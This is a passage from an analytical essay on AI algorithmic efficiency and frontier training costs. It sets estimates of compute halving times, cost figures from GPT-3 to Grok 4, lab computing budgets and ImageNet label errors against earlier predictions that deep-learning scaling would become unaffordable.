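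Savings in operations are also not the same as savings in money. Bartoldson and colleagues took ResNet-50, a common image network, and split its large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. The number of operations fell considerably, but the network ran more slowly, because the chip spent more time moving data. (The opposite error is possible too. Hernandez and Brown left out gains from less precise arithmetic and from keeping chips busier, both of which save money without reducing the count.)

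Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the Transformer matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. DeepMind's AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go with an eighth of the compute about one year later, though that was one laboratory improving its own system. Researchers had put a lot of effort into all of these tasks and made a lot of progress on them, and Hernandez and Brown were unsure how far the rates would apply to other tasks.

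### Estimates from published results

A drawback of measuring progress at a fixed threshold is that the result depends on the threshold chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) illustrates this with ImageNet. It estimates that the compute a network needs to get 60 percent of images right on its first guess halves every 7.7 months. The estimated halving time is 5.4 months for 84 percent and under three weeks for 88 percent. Old methods would need an enormous amount of compute to reach 88 percent, if they could reach it at all, so almost any method that gets there looks like a huge improvement.

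They avoided choosing a threshold by fitting one statistical model to many published results. Their data were an extended version of the 2020 study's own ImageNet collection, covering 124 models. In the fitted model, accuracy depends on "effective compute" and "effective data", meaning the actual amounts multiplied by factors that can grow every year as methods improve. For compute, the relation is

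log(effective compute) = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

One more year of algorithmic progress helps about as much as multiplying compute by 2.7. After resampling the data to allow for uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time runs from under four months to 25 months, which corresponds to annual gains from about tenfold down to 1.4-fold. They found no clear sign that methods had become better at using a limited number of images.

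Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, including Neil Thompson, the lead author of the 2020 study, applied the same idea to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that developers had tested on standard collections of Wikipedia articles and news text. They modified the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted at DeepMind so that effective parameters and effective data grew exponentially with time. After comparing about 90 versions of this statistical model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, they estimated that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, which is close to a threefold reduction each year.

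Ho and colleagues' rate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It excludes later improvements, such as fine-tuning a model for particular tasks or prompting it to reason step by step, which can greatly improve its performance at programming and mathematics. For those uses, the rate probably understates the total gain from better methods.

### The time trend in the 2020 study

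The 2020 study behind the $100 billion projection considered improvements in methods. It cites Hernandez and Brown's work, and its supplement adds the year of publication to the ImageNet regression as a stand-in for those improvements. Each year lowers the logarithm of the error by 0.04, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 0.11, so three years of better methods lower the error about as much as ten times the compute. Thompson and colleagues got the same rate from their larger dataset in 2022.

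Tenfold every three years is 2.15-fold a year, which falls within the range of the dedicated studies:

| Estimate | Task | Compute needed halves every | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet on ImageNet | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet, all models | 11 months | 2.2-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet, all models | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
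| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | 8 months | 2.8-fold |

The study estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed error rate was falling by more than half every year, but it did not use this rate in its projections or show it in its table. The costs in the table come from the hardware-burden regressions, which have no time trend, and they don't account for methods not yet invented.

Thompson and colleagues were cautious about the trend because better methods might mainly improve performance "away from the cutting-edge", and developing them might itself require more computing power.

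ImageNet records from 2019 to 2022 offer a rough test of whether better methods reduce the computing needed at the frontier. Google's CoCa set its record with 3.7 times the hardware burden of Noisy Student, while the 2020 exponent of 14 implies it would need about 31 times. If better methods account for the difference, they improved about eightfold in two and a half years, close to the sevenfold improvement that the time trend predicts. With the exponent of 9, however, the improvement is only 2.4-fold, and some of it came from a much larger collection of images. Better methods did help at the frontier, but how much they helped is uncertain.

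Erdil and Besiroglu's results give the worry some support. They estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to the improvement between pairs of well-known models. Better algorithms account for 71 percent of the gain in accuracy from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, which came out about four years later. They account for 25 percent of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to Google's later BiT-L, with compute accounting for half and data for the rest.

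A curve fitted across the whole field already includes some innovation, which complicates the charge that the table held methods fixed. Allowing for the year of publication raised the 2022 edition's ImageNet exponent from 12.1 to 15.5. Cutting error from 9 to 5 percent takes about 1,200 times the compute at the lower exponent and 9,000 times at the higher one. Any estimate that subtracts future improvements in methods should start from the larger number, which adds about two and a half years at the study's rate. Thompson and colleagues did not report such an adjustment for the 13 models behind the $100 billion figure.

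### How long the gap would take to close

At the measured rate of improvement, a factor of ten every three years, the 2020 study's 100,000-fold gap to a 5 percent error rate would take an estimated 15 years to close. The table gives estimates for other rates of improvement and for the 567-fold gap in the 2022 edition. The hardware rate is 35 percent a year.

| What improves | Gain per year | 100,000-fold gap | 567-fold gap |
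|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, at the AlexNet rate | 1.7-fold | 22 years | 12 years |
| Methods, at the 2020 study's rate | 2.15-fold | 15 years | 8.3 years |
| Methods, at threefold a year | 3-fold | 10.5 years | 5.8 years |
| Methods at the study's rate, plus hardware | 2.9-fold | 10.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Methods at threefold a year, plus hardware | 4-fold | 8.2 years | 4.5 years |

The 100,000-fold gap, counted from July 2020, closes between late 2028 and 2042. The 567-fold gap, counted from July 2022, closes between early 2027 and 2034.

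These dates assume a 5 percent model that costs about $1 million, and a larger budget would make them earlier. With $100 million to spend, costs have to fall only 1,000-fold from the first edition's $100 billion. That takes about five years at the fastest rate in the table and nine at the study's own rate without hardware improvements.

These are calculations, not forecasts, and I would put more weight on their order of magnitude than on any date. They assume that image classification keeps attracting the effort that produced the past gains, but after 2022 much of that effort went to language models. They also assume that methods keep improving at the same rate whatever happens to computing budgets, which is doubtful for reasons given below. Still, even the slowest row gives a very different picture from a table of costs based on 2020 hardware and methods, because the cost of reaching a fixed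 target can fall from absurd to ordinary over one or two decades.

### Why spending at the frontier does not fall

A developer can use an efficiency gain to train last year's model for less money or a better model for the same money. Laboratories competing to have the best model mostly do the latter, and also add more compute. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the growth in compute by the gain in efficiency for 2012 to 2018, in a part of their paper they called speculative. The largest experiments used 300,000 times more compute, and methods became 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

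If methods become three times as efficient and the scaling exponent is 9, as in the 2020 study, a developer with a fixed budget can lower the error from 10 percent to about 8.9 percent. A rival with the same methods that also triples its budget can reach 7.8 percent. The better methods help both equally, so a developer can still get ahead only by spending more.

In this simple picture, better methods shift the curve without making it less steep. Every error rate takes less compute to reach, but halving the field's current error rate still takes 512 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues made this point in 2022, writing that developers each year both use the better algorithms and scale up their models. In their view, efficiency gains were encouraging but did not relieve the growing computational burden.

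Language models fit this description. Ho and colleagues estimate that growth in compute contributed more to better text prediction than algorithms did, even though algorithms improved rapidly. Premise 3 is therefore largely right about the frontier, where better methods sped up progress instead of lowering costs, but wrong about fixed targets, given enough time.

### Gains that depend on scale

Better methods may not improve efficiency by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on language models in which the gain depends strongly on the amount of compute. It measures gains relative to the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one word at a time. At the performance a Transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the tested innovations together improved efficiency only 7.9-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from algorithms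 could be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. Both amounts of compute are tiny, as GPT-3 took about 30 million times the larger one.

This differs greatly from the earlier estimate. If the compute needed halves every eight months, efficiency grows about 90,000-fold over the eleven years that Ho and colleagues studied. Both findings can be right if newer designs need less additional compute for each reduction in error. Suppose that halving the error takes 100 times the compute with an old design and 30 times with a new one, and that the two start out equal. After one halving the new design is 3.3 times as efficient, and after two it is 11 times as efficient. The measured gain therefore grows as developers scale up, even if nobody invents anything new.

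Ho and colleagues tested versions of their model in which scaling exponents differed between designs or changed over time. These versions predicted the held-out results almost as well as the one they chose, so their data aren't enough to determine with confidence whether methods improved by a steady factor each year or became better at using large amounts of compute.

Some older evidence also suggests that certain inventions help only when there is a lot of compute to use, while others help at any size. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, modernised a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Better training techniques cut its error by 60 percent without making it larger. But a miniature version of the Transformer design for images did poorly when limited to the same compute as the 1989 network.

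According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 percent of the efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from the better balance between parameters and data that DeepMind introduced with Chinchilla. Efficiency gains in AlexNet-level image recognition were more even, and the largest step, GoogLeNet, accounts for about 39 percent of the total on the same scale. If most of the gains in language models came from one or two changes, an average of threefold a year is a poor guide to any particular year, and projecting it over a decade assumes that somebody will find another change as large as the Transformer.

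This supports Thompson and colleagues' caution that better methods may need more compute. It also means the premises about methods and money are not independent. If budgets had stopped growing in 2020, developers would have lost the extra compute and probably part of the efficiency gains, so progress would have slowed by more than the table of closing times suggests.

Research on better methods also costs money. Hernandez and Brown noted that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and thought this growth was probably important for keeping up the pace of algorithmic improvement.

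### Catching up and moving ahead

Most of these measurements describe catch-up progress, a fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could already do. Frontier progress is the gain that a better method gives a developer who is trying to do something for the first time with the largest budget available.

Measuring frontier progress directly would mean training an old design at today's largest scale, which nobody wants to pay for. Hernandez and Brown suggested extrapolating the old design's scaling curve instead. They suspected that the gains before a capability first appears are larger than the gains afterwards. For example, scaling up DeepMind's early game-playing network until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more. A study that begins with AlphaGo leaves out that reduction.

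Developers catching up to an existing model have an advantage because they can learn from it. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. If the large model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the small one matches it on some test with 10²³, the measured efficiency gain is 100-fold. But the small model depended on the large one, and training both took slightly more compute than training the large one alone. The same problem arises, less visibly, when developers use a strong model to write or select training data for a weaker one.

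The cost of matching existing models can therefore fall rapidly while frontier methods improve much more slowly. This matters for the ImageNet target because no model had reached 5 percent error. The first developer to get there would have had no better classifier to imitate, and only later developers could have counted on the full catch-up rate.

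## What frontier training has cost since 2019

Premise 4 of the cost argument was that spending could not rise much further. Testing that premise requires knowing what the largest training runs have cost. Developers rarely publish this, so outsiders have to estimate it, and estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of 20 depending on what they include.

### Three prices for one training run

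Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimate amortised cost by charging each run for the value its hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. The full study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, gives the calculation:

1. Add up the price of the chips, the rest of the servers and the network that connects them.
2. Reduce this for age. Newer chips offer more computing for the money, so the researchers assume that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year.
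3. Charge the run for the time it uses. By a straight-line approximation, a chip that trains for a full year costs the run 32 percent of its value when training began.
4. Add the cost of electricity.

If a developer trains for 100 days on a new cluster that cost $1 billion, the amortised hardware cost is about $88 million. If the cluster is already two years old, the amortised cost drops to $46 million. The purchase price is therefore 11 to 22 times the amortised cost for the same run.

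Estimates based on cloud rental prices average about twice the amortised ones. They are probably too high for most frontier models, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* gives GPT-4 an amortised training cost of $40 million and a hardware purchase price of $800 million. Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, using estimates from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, puts the training cost at $79 million. All three figures can be right. The purchase price shows how much capital a developer needed to start, while the amortised cost is a better guide to what the developer has to earn back from the model.

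The gap is wider for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which cost $30 million by the amortised estimate and $192 million by the AI Index's. Google designs its own chips and doesn't sell them, so they have no market price. Cottier's team estimated that one of these chips, the TPU v4, cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a comparable graphics chip would have sold for about $12,100. They used $5,200, a value in between that could be off by more than a factor of two in either direction.

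AI chips make up 44 percent of the amortised cost on average. The other server components account for 29 percent, the network between servers for 17 percent and energy for 9 percent. These figures exclude researchers' pay. For four models the study examined in more detail, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors and GPT-4 had 284.

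### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

These are the main published estimates, with the measure that each one uses:

| Model | Released | Cost | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4.6 million | Rental price, final run |
| | | $4 million | Amortised hardware, all development |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | Amortised hardware and energy, final run |
| | | $79 million | Rental price, final run |
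| | | $90 million | Amortised hardware, all development |
| | | Over $100 million | Sam Altman's statement, measure unknown |
| | | $800 million | Purchase price of the hardware |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | $30 million | Amortised hardware and energy, final run |
| | | $192 million | Rental price, final run |
| OpenAI's models of April 2024 to March 2025, including GPT-4.5 | | About $500 million in total | Rental price, final runs |
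| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | About $2 per chip-hour, similar to a rental price |

Epoch AI estimated the Grok 4 figure from what was known about the training of Grok 3, xAI's previous model, and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. The figure is equivalent to 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. The $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3 assumes a rental price of about $1.50 per chip-hour, so the two estimates are reasonably comparable. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost rose about 107-fold in five years, or 2.5-fold a year.

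Training compute rose much faster than costs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. That is growth of a little over fourfold a year, within Epoch's range of four- to sixfold for frontier language models since 2020. Costs could rise more slowly because an H100 is rated nearly eight times as fast as the V100 in the GPT-3 calculation, while the price per chip-hour was only about a third higher. The Grok 4 estimate also implies that the chips spent less time idle.

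A larger sample gives almost the same growth in cost. In a regression on 41 frontier models, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that amortised cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices or hardware purchase prices instead gave 2.5-fold. Leaving out Google's chips, whose costs are the least certain, raised the rate to about threefold. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a separate estimate, equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. The growth rates are fairly similar across these measures, although the cost of any one model varies widely with the measure used.

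The study projected that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That projection starts from GPT-4's $40 million and assumes costs grow 2.4-fold a year. Starting from the AI Index's $79 million and using the growth rate estimated from rental prices gives $1 billion around the end of 2025. For July 2025, the two projections give about $310 million and $670 million, and the estimated cost of Grok 4 falls between them.

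Costs have risen more slowly than some people in the industry expected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. According to published estimates, OpenAI's final runs for a full year of releases cost about half that amount in total.

Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots Epoch AI's cost data up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. This is weak evidence that costs levelled off after Grok 4, because developers have disclosed little about their closed models since early 2025, and a more expensive run could easily be missing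 from the data.

### Most research computing happens outside the final run

The final training run is a small part of what developers spend on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these costs for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their research spending when they went public. They estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute and compared it with research spending over a period that began one quarter earlier, since developers pay for a model before they release it.

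| Company | R&D compute spending over a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The shares are imprecise, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent. The final run's share of the computation is probably higher than its share of spending, because chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run.

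These results suggest that the earlier study's estimates of total development cost may be too low. Cottier's team assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, based mainly on models from 2020 to 2022. At OpenAI in 2024, total research spending was about ten times the cost of the final runs. That total is broader, because it includes research that isn't tied to any particular model. Still, a developer has to pay for that research to stay at the frontier, and the cost of a final run is a poor guide to how much it will spend.

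GPT-5 is an example of how the final training run can shrink while a company's computing grows. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5, released that August, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for good answers, could bring large improvements. Applying this to a smaller model was quicker and cheaper than scaling up the reinforcement learning for a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the decrease to be temporary, since OpenAI could later scale up both stages.

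Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI had plenty of chips and chose the smaller run because it judged that compute would help more elsewhere. A slowdown in the size of final runs is therefore poor evidence that developers have run out of money, and it doesn't show that progress has slowed.

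### What the laboratories spend on all their computing

Total computing bills, which also cover serving customers, have grown faster than the cost of final training runs. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Anthropic's spending started from a much lower base than OpenAI's but has grown faster, at fourfold a year compared with threefold, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

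Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing support these figures. Its spending tripled to $7.33 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and reached $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that an amended filing showed spending over the first nine months of 2026 up $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, from a year earlier. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter.

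Serving customers accounts for part of the increase. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the first-half total went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, compared with at least $1.2 billion a year earlier. If Anthropic spent the same share on final training runs as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs cost about $570 million over the six months, divided among several models. At MiniMax's share, they would have cost $1.3 billion. Anthropic could therefore have afforded a single $1 billion run in 2026, but its accounts don't show that it paid for one.

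### Pesenti's two claims

Pesenti was right that costs could not keep rising tenfold a year. They rose only two- to threefold a year between the seven-figure experiments he described in December 2019 and Grok 4, which cost $490 million. The lower rate assumes a starting cost of $10 million, and the higher rate assumes $1 million.

He was wrong that nobody could afford a nine-figure run. According to Altman, GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and it came out a little over three years after the Wired interview. At rental prices, the first run in the table to cost that much is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which came out nine months after GPT-4. Both models cost well under $100 million on the stricter amortised measure, so his limit held for longer on that basis. But even on that measure, the most expensive run had reached hundreds of millions of dollars by 2026, according to Poleg.

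No published estimate for a single training run reaches $1 billion. This part of Pesenti's prediction has held so far, but his reason, that nobody could afford such a run, has not. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. It could have spent a fifth of that on one model, but chose to divide the money among many experiments.

### The dates given by Carey and by Lohn and Musser

Carey calculated that the largest experiment would cost $20 billion by early 2023, the most a company could spend, and $200 billion by mid-2024, the most the US government could spend. Grok 4 cost about 2.5 percent of the lower limit. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year from that level, they will reach $20 billion in late 2029 and $200 billion in 2032.

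Carey's dates were too early mainly because costs grew much more slowly than OpenAI's trend line implied. The limits may also have been too low. OpenAI, a small research laboratory when Carey was writing, planned to spend two and a half times the $20 billion company limit on computing in 2026, although nobody is known to have spent $20 billion on one experiment.

Lohn and Musser's trend line passed $450 million at the end of 2021. The first known model to cost that much was Grok 4, three and a half years later, when their line had reached about $2.5 trillion. They were right that the trend had to break by about the start of 2025, but it had broken well before they published. They also judged that nobody would soon spend $13.25 billion, the cost of the search for the Higgs boson, on one model. That has held up, though OpenAI's whole cloud bill passed that amount in 2025.

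Their warning about the supply of chips was the furthest from what happened. Their trend line implied that training a December 2025 model would occupy every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. At the efficiency xAI achieved, those chips together could have trained Grok 4 in about 15 hours.

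That leaves a lot of room for larger runs, but the leading laboratories are using it up. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop then, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and developers could still train new models on the chips they had.

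## Benchmark error and economic value as measures of return

Developers paid for much larger training runs than Pesenti thought possible, but premise 5 is that the gains are not worth the price. In their *IEEE Spectrum* article, Thompson and colleagues wrote that halving the ImageNet error takes over 500 times the compute, and called this "a devastatingly high price". Whether the price is too high depends on what the improvement is worth, and their regressions contain no data on that. Concluding that it is too high relies on an unstated assumption that a model's value tracks its error on a fixed benchmark.

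Performance is again one divided by the error rate. If value grows as performance to the power m, and the compute required grows as performance to the ninth power, doubling the value takes 2 to the power 9/m times as much compute. That is 512 times as much if m is 1, eight times if m is 3, and twice if m is 9. If m is above 9, value grows faster than the compute required.

Even if m is 1, a larger run can be worth its cost. If a $1 million model earns $1 billion, a $512 million model that halves the error and earns $2 billion adds $1 billion for an extra $511 million. The next halving would cost about $262 billion and add only $2 billion. The point at which further halvings cost more than they add depends on m and on what the first model earns, and the fitted curve gives neither.

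### Errors in ImageNet's labels

ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of a given class and asked people whether each picture contained it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes three problems with the resulting labels. Many pictures show several objects but have only one label. Annotators who saw a single suggested label could accept a poor one, so a feather boa was labelled "quill". A few pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same.

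"Are We Done with ImageNet?" relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers use for testing. Several models proposed candidate labels, and five people judged the candidates for each of the roughly 25,000 images on which the models and the old label did not all agree. Measured against the new labels, the original labels are right 90.02 percent of the time, and Noisy Student scored 90.55 percent. So a month before the first edition of the cost study came out, a model was already slightly better than ImageNet's own labels at naming what people saw in the pictures.

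Progress on the original labels had also become a weaker sign of real progress. Each extra point of accuracy on them went with 0.86 points on the new labels among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Some of the difference came from models learning quirks of the original labelling process. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label about 30 percent of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71 percent of the time.

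Two other studies counted wrong labels differently. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag 5,440 suspicious images and showed each one to five people. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it, which gave 2,916 errors. This is a lower bound, because nobody checked the other images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, asked trained annotators to check every image with help from AI models. They found about 12 percent of the labels wrong, including 3.8 percent where the image shows nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

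These counts change what a 5 or 1 percent error rate means. Even a model that is right about every correctly labelled image can only reach such a rate by also giving the dataset's wrong answer for many of the others:

| Study | Original labels judged wrong | Wrong labels a model must match for 5% error | For 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5.8% (lower bound) | at least 14% | at least 83% |
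| Beyer and colleagues | 10.0% | at least 50% | at least 90% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 12.1% | at least 59% | at least 92% |

(The figure for Beyer and colleagues leaves out about 3,000 images for which they found no valid label.)

A model can match wrong labels because the training images were labeled by the same process, and it can learn the typical mistakes of that process. By Volkov and colleagues' count, CoCa must have matched at least a quarter of the wrong labels to reach its record error of 9.0 percent. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced the mistakes more than smaller ones did. Part of the projected $100 billion would therefore have paid for imitating annotators' errors, which has no value to users. For the 1 percent target, imitating these errors would have been most of the task.

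Classifiers still had room to improve. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models on a version of the test that accepts several labels per image. The best models scored over 97 percent. Human reviewers found that nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct answers, but that about 40 percent were obviously wrong.

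### General models and the 2022 edition

After 2022, most of the spending went to general language models such as Grok 4, which cost roughly 250 times as much to train as CoCa. Thompson and colleagues had left these models out of their revised study, which covers only benchmarks "with exact right and wrong answers", a reasonable rule for measuring error precisely.

ImageNet error is a very poor guide to the economic value of models like OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of 2026. In tests by Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 matched the original label for 72.5 percent of the images that show a valid class, while EVA-02, a specialised image model, matched 91.3 percent. Beyer and colleagues list VGG-16, an image network from 2014, at 71.6 percent, about the same as GPT-5.4. OpenAI did not build GPT-5.4 to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the score understates what it can recognise.

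A general model also spreads its training cost over many uses. The *Spectrum* article considered a similar idea called meta-learning, in which a single system learns from varied data and then works in many areas. Thompson and colleagues thought meta-learning was far from fulfilling its promise. They pointed out that the performance of image classifiers fell by more than 10 percent on new pictures that researchers had collected to resemble the originals, and inferred that a general system might need an enormous amount of data. Language models did need that much data, and developers got it from the internet.

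### When a small fall in error is worth a lot

Many jobs consist of a chain of steps in which one mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of completing a 20-step task correctly. At 99 percent per step, the chance rises to 82 percent (0.99²⁰). Someone who has to redo about two tasks in three may prefer to do all of them by hand, while someone who has to redo about one in five may save a lot of time.

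The gain is largest near a threshold. Suppose a customer will only buy a system that succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. Cutting the error per step from 1.2 to 1 percent raises the success rate on the 20-step task from 79 to 82 percent, which makes the system saleable. With a scaling exponent of 9, that cut takes about five times the compute, which could easily be worth paying for.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same argument about the length of task a model can complete, and suggests that length may be a better indicator of economic value than accuracy on single steps. A model that is right 95 percent of the time per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps. At 99 percent accuracy the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent to nearly 700, although this last improvement in accuracy would look negligible on a test of single steps.

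This argument is weaker than it looks, though. The length of task a model can complete is roughly proportional to one divided by its error per step, so halving the error doubles the length. Thompson and colleagues define performance the same way, as one divided by the error. If compute grows as the ninth power of performance, a task five times as long takes about 2 million times the compute. Steep returns therefore require either a threshold or customers who will pay far more for longer tasks.

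The assumption of independent steps is also only approximate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that a model's accuracy per step does not stay constant over a long task, and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, proposed a similar model based on time, in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task.

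### The case for poor returns

Ord also wrote *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), a well-known argument that scaling has poor returns, published by the research organisation Forethought. The charts that developers present as evidence of smooth progress usually plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required by the same factor. Ord notes that GPT-3 was noticeably better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but that each took about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. He argues that in most areas of life, people would take the need for such increases as proof that an approach was scaling badly.

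Ord accepts that progress over time has been impressive. His complaint is about progress per unit of resources, and he does not conclude that the spending was a mistake. Financial returns may grow much faster than technical quality, and if they grow faster than the cost, it makes sense for a few companies to invest as much as they can. Ord thinks the early believers in scaling were impressed because a large company could afford even a run thousands of times larger than any before, and the possible benefits were vast. His argument therefore supports the steep curves of premise 1 but does not settle premise 5.

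The *Spectrum* article describes a deep-learning system that markedly improved a large European supermarket chain's predictions of which products customers would buy. The chain's executives dropped the system because they judged that training and running it would cost too much. Thompson and colleagues do not name the chain or give figures, so readers cannot check the calculation. The story is plausible, though, because the chain could use the predictions only in its own shops, and savings there had to cover the whole cost.

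Their other examples come from leading laboratories. DeepMind did not try several designs for an important part of its StarCraft-playing system because the training would have cost too much. OpenAI found a mistake in how it had set up GPT-3 but left it in because retraining, at over $4 million, was too expensive. It later spent many times that amount on GPT-4, so its unwillingness to pay for a small correction did not mean it would refuse to pay for a better model.

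### Whether capability kept rising

A single benchmark is a bad test of the cost argument's conclusion that progress slows, because weak models score close to zero on it and strong models score close to full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many overlapping benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI (2025), it can compare frontier models with models trained with 100,000 times less compute. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

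| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 167 |

The scores come from slightly different editions of the index. From o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, and it rose at least as fast from Gemini 3 Pro onwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024. On this measure, progress sped up during the years when the warnings implied it would slow.

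More compute in the final training run was not the only cause of the acceleration. The acceleration also roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training, although developers had also moved much of their effort away from the older approach. These rates fit the weaker version of the cost argument, in which the field has to change its methods to keep up its pace.

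The index isn't measured in units of economic value, so a ten-point gain could be worth billions of dollars or very little, depending on which tasks become possible and how many people need them done. It also leaves out what each point cost to achieve. It is based on models answering test questions on their own, while most of their users are people trying to get a job done.

### Experiments with people at work

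In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the Yale economist Ali Merali directly measured how training compute affects paid work. Merali recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, who completed 1,800 short tasks in total. Merali randomly gave each translator one of 13 language models or no AI, and paid a bonus for translations that experienced professionals graded highly.

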